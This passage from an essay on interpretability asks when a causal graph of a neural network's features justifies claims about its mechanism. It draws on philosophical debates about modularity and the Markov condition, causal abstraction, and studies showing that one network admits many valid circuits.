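The French and code features from the earlier example are each active in 10% of prompts, independently of each other, and each has an arrow to a later feature. That later feature might respond only to French text that contains code (AND), or to any text that is French or contains code (OR). The arrows are the same in both cases, but the later feature is active in 1% of prompts under AND and 19% under OR. On a French text with code, switching off the French feature turns off the later one only under AND.

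This function is easy to recover, because two on/off features have only four combinations and a researcher can produce all of them by patching. Many features have too many combinations to try, so researchers have to assume a form for the function, such as a weighted sum followed by a threshold, and check it on a sample of combinations.

Knowing how the output depends on the inputs doesn't determine the algorithm's intermediate steps. For example, a program can compute the exclusive-or of A and B as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same output for every input, so data about inputs and outputs can't distinguish them.

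A network with two hidden units can illustrate this:

h₁ = max(0, A + B)

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

When the inputs are 0 or 1, h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1, h₂ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the output is the exclusive-or of the inputs. The graph has an arrow from each input to each hidden unit, and from each hidden unit to the output. The graph would be the same if the output were h₁ + 2h₂, which is 4 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1.

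### From modularity to the Markov condition

A causal graph would show more about a mechanism if each arrow stood for a separate part of it. Philosophers express this idea as modularity, the requirement that one could disrupt each causal relation in a system without disrupting the others.

Hausman and Woodward use modularity to defend the Causal Markov condition. Evans and Shrapnel, in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*, set out the premises of their argument:

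1. Each cause that the model omits directly affects only one variable in the model, and has no connection with the others except through that variable's effects.
2. Someone could intervene on any variable X, setting it without regard to its usual causes.
3. If X does not cause Y, intervening on X leaves the probability distribution of Y unchanged. This is the premise that expresses modularity.
4. A variable's direct causes and omitted causes together determine its value.
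5. Correlations never arise spontaneously, so every correlation has a causal explanation.

When X's parents are held fixed, X can vary only because of its omitted causes (premise 4), which affect nothing except X and its effects (premise 1). The remaining variation in X therefore works like a natural intervention. It affects Y only if X causes Y (premise 3), and premise 5 rules out an unexplained coincidence between X and Y. So if X does not cause Y, Y is independent of X given X's parents.

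The argument derives the Causal Markov condition from modularity, but inferring mechanisms from a graph requires deriving modularity from the condition. That inference fails because a forward pass satisfies the condition even relative to a graph whose only arrows run from the prompt to each activation. A set of selected features also fails to satisfy premise 1, because it omits the prompt, which is a cause of almost all of them.

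Evans and Shrapnel also doubt that the premises are more basic than the conclusion. Hausman and Woodward admit that premise 5 is close to the claim that the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, which is equivalent to the condition. Another objection is that the argument covers only pairs of variables. Omitted causes related by an exclusive-or could be independent in pairs but not jointly, and ruling this out requires an extra assumption.

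### Cartwright's toaster and carburettor

Cartwright rejects modularity as a general feature of causal systems. In *Modularity* (2001), she describes a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the circuit. Bolts fix the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack without also moving the lever while the toaster is working properly. Cartwright does not count the bolting as a separate cause of the rack's movement, because doing so would confuse causes operating inside the toaster with the reasons why the toaster operates as it does.

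In *Causation*, Cartwright gives the example of a carburettor, whose chamber's shape helps determine how air pressure affects the airflow, how the airflow draws in petrol, and several other relations. An engineer can't change one of these relations without changing the rest. Judea Pearl illustrates modularity with a circuit diagram in which every connection has its own physical mechanism, but Cartwright points out that such a design would waste space and materials in a carburettor.

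She also suspects that defenders of modularity confuse what makes a causal claim true with what makes it easy to test. Experiments are simple if every effect has a cause of its own. But universal modularity seems to imply that nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or that what happens inside such a bomb isn't causation.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledge that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps in their 1999 argument. They reconstruct the argument but do not accept all her criticisms, and they dispute her claim that the Causal Markov condition typically fails when causes act probabilistically. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) responds that the proof is still invalid. She adds that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their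 effects. Premise 3 does have this form, since its contrapositive is that if intervening on X changes Y, then X causes Y.

The carburettor is the more useful example for interpretability. It has a mechanism, and a causal graph of it could be correct even though the arrows don't correspond to separate parts. The same could be true of a language model.

### Is a trained network modular?

Individual activations are modular in one sense, because a researcher can overwrite any of them and the code will still compute everything downstream with the same functions. Self-repair doesn't violate this kind of modularity if the later components are applying unchanged functions to different inputs.

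It is hard to change one relation between activations without changing others, because the relations share weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so editing them to stop plural information from passing between two particular words would normally affect other pairs of words too. A researcher can block the route for one pair by patching what a later component reads, but this doesn't mean that the network has a separate part for that pair.

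Superposition, in which a model represents more features than an activation has coordinates, creates another kind of sharing. Suppose a neuron takes the dot product of an activation and a weight vector w before applying its nonlinear function. The arrow to the neuron from a feature with direction d then has strength w · d. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the directions add up to zero, so the three strengths do too. If the strengths are 1, 0 and −1, no change to the weights could remove the first arrow and leave the others unchanged, because 0, 0 and −1 don't add up to zero.

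SAE dictionaries with far more features than coordinates restrict a neuron's arrow strengths in the same way.

Normalisation also connects features. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions have strengths of 3 and 4, and normalisation divides the vector by its length, 5. The next block receives strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Turning off the first feature raises the second strength the block receives to 1. If the graph has an arrow to a later feature from the second feature but not from the first, this intervention violates premise 3, because it changes a later feature that the first doesn't cause according to the graph. Adding the missing arrow would fix the violation, but the same reasoning would require arrows from nearly every feature in the stream.

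These extra arrows may be very weak. If a feature accounts for 1% of the vector's squared length, and its direction is perpendicular to the rest, removing it strengthens the others by about 0.5%. A sparse graph can then be approximately modular. When Mueller, Lee and colleagues moved two SAE features together, they found nearly additive effects, which suggests that interference between features is sometimes small.

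### Causes and constituents

An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads. If "the block's output" means the vector stored in memory, the heads cause it, and a researcher can overwrite it without changing the heads. But if it means the total contribution of the heads, changing it requires changing at least one head, so the heads are parts of the output rather than causes of it. Similarly, separate features for plural people and plural things may both be part of how a layer tracks plurality, without causing the layer to track it.

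Philosophers call a part of a mechanism constitutively relevant if it contributes to the mechanism's behaviour. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test for this called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. For example, ablating an attention head might stop a block from copying names, and a prompt that makes the block copy names might activate the head.

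Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that an intervention on the whole can't be surgical, because the whole is not distinct from its parts. Anything that changes the whole's behaviour also changes some of the parts directly. A prompt that activates both the head and the block doesn't show that one influences the other.

Gebharter proposed in 2017 that constitution behaves formally like deterministic direct causation, so that PC could find constituents as well as causes. Lorenzo Casini and Baumgartner replied that mechanisms often violate PC's assumptions. For example, suppose two attention heads vary independently, S is the sum of their contributions, and a later feature Z depends only on S and random error. The heads determine S, so PC fails as it did on the three features in layers 4, 8 and 12. It draws arrows from the heads to their sum and leaves Z with no connections.

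Independence tests can't show whether the arrows into S represent causation or constitution, but researchers studying a language model know how S is defined and can determine this from the definition.

### When a simpler model is a correct summary

Causal abstraction deals with constitution by putting the whole and its parts in separate models. Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction can be constructed using only three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable.

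Researchers often use interchange interventions to test whether an abstraction is valid. They set a variable in the abstraction to the value it has on another input, do the same to the corresponding part of the network, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the outputs match.

In the network with two hidden units, we could replace h₁ with a variable OR that is on when h₁ is 1 or 2, and summarize the network as "the output is on if OR is on and AND is off". Suppose only A is on, and we replace h₁ with its value from a run where both inputs are on. Now h₁ is 2 and h₂ is still 0, so the network's output is 2, but the summary predicts 1. If we count any output above 0.5 as "on", the summary and the network agree on every possible swap. The summary therefore correctly predicts whether the output is on, but not its exact value.

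An ordinary intervention replaces the entire function that determines a variable's value, so it can't isolate a quantity that is spread over overlapping neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore also allow interventions that edit the existing function. Some families of these edits work like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables.

For example, h₁ − h₂ is 0 when both inputs are off and 1 otherwise, so it equals OR. The output is (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, which is OR minus AND. A researcher can set OR to 0 without affecting AND by subtracting the current value of h₁ − h₂ from h₁. With these new variables, "A or B, but not both" also matches the exact outputs. "Count the inputs and subtract two if both are on" is still a correct description of the same network, using the original variables.

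### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives systematically. They trained a network to compute an exclusive-or. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that still gave the right answers after they removed everything else.

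They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "off" and "on". A neuron whose value is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many inputs are on acts as OR if the cut is at 0.5 and as AND if it is at 1.5. Later neurons rule out some of these interpretations, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement it. They tested two of the 56 exclusive-or formulas that would fit in the network. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

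As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks where the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The interpretation counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

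Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how many explanations a typical behaviour would have.

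Some of these explanations may not conflict. The count-based and OR-based descriptions of our small network predict the same result for every intervention on its hidden units, so choosing between them is like choosing coordinates. Two explanations are rivals in a stronger sense if they predict different results for some intervention. Testing more interventions, or measuring the output more finely, can then rule one out.

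Méloux and colleagues note that researchers who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. For researchers who need one, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for all the network's internal states and giving causal reasons for leaving components out. Preferring the sparsest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Different circuits for one computation

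*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies the same problem in language models. The model's task is to predict D from a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C. The researchers sorted tokens into four groups by how common they were in the training data, and added a control group sampled by frequency. They ran Automated Circuit Discovery three times on each of the five groups in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

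The circuits differed between groups and were larger for rare tokens, but these differences in the graphs don't establish that the models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. Connections found for only one group also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups didn't disrupt the copying. Repeated searches on the same group also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

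A circuit's measured accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers tested it. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of each selected component instead of only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore seem to work because of connections that are missing from its graph.

To check that their methods could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised mapping after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. The circuit search found different graphs for the two rules, and the transfer tests showed that the circuits also worked differently.

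The title goes further than the evidence, though. The experiments found no reliable sign that the model uses different computations for rare and common tokens, but a model that always ran two copying procedures in parallel could produce the same results. The study also didn't examine features inside components. Like the findings of Méloux and colleagues, its results imply that a single circuit doesn't identify a unique mechanism. But showing that several circuits are interchangeable doesn't reveal which algorithm they implement.

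### When the step from graph to mechanism is justified

A correct causal graph describes a mechanism only if its variables are distinct from one another and the researcher knows the function that determines each variable from its parents. These functions must hold in every state the claim covers, including states where several variables change together. The description must also predict the results of interventions, with the output measured as finely as the claim requires. The researcher should vary the parts left out of the description to check that they don't affect the behaviour. If the claim is that each arrow is a separate mechanism, it must also be possible to change each one without altering the others. Claiming that the algorithm is unique requires ruling out other algorithms.

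Our network with two hidden units meets all of these conditions except uniqueness when its inputs are 0 or 1. Nothing is missing from its graph, and every arrow has its own weight, which we can set to zero without changing the others. The formula h₁ − 2h₂ gives the correct output for all six possible combinations of the two units' values. "Count the inputs and subtract two if both are on" therefore describes a mechanism.

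The InterpBench transformers come close to meeting the conditions because researchers trained them to implement known programs. The training rewarded each model when its output after an activation swap matched the program's prediction, and when components outside the intended circuit did not affect the output. A researcher can check both properties by intervening on the trained model. If both hold, the program is a well-supported description of the model's mechanism, though another program might fit equally well.
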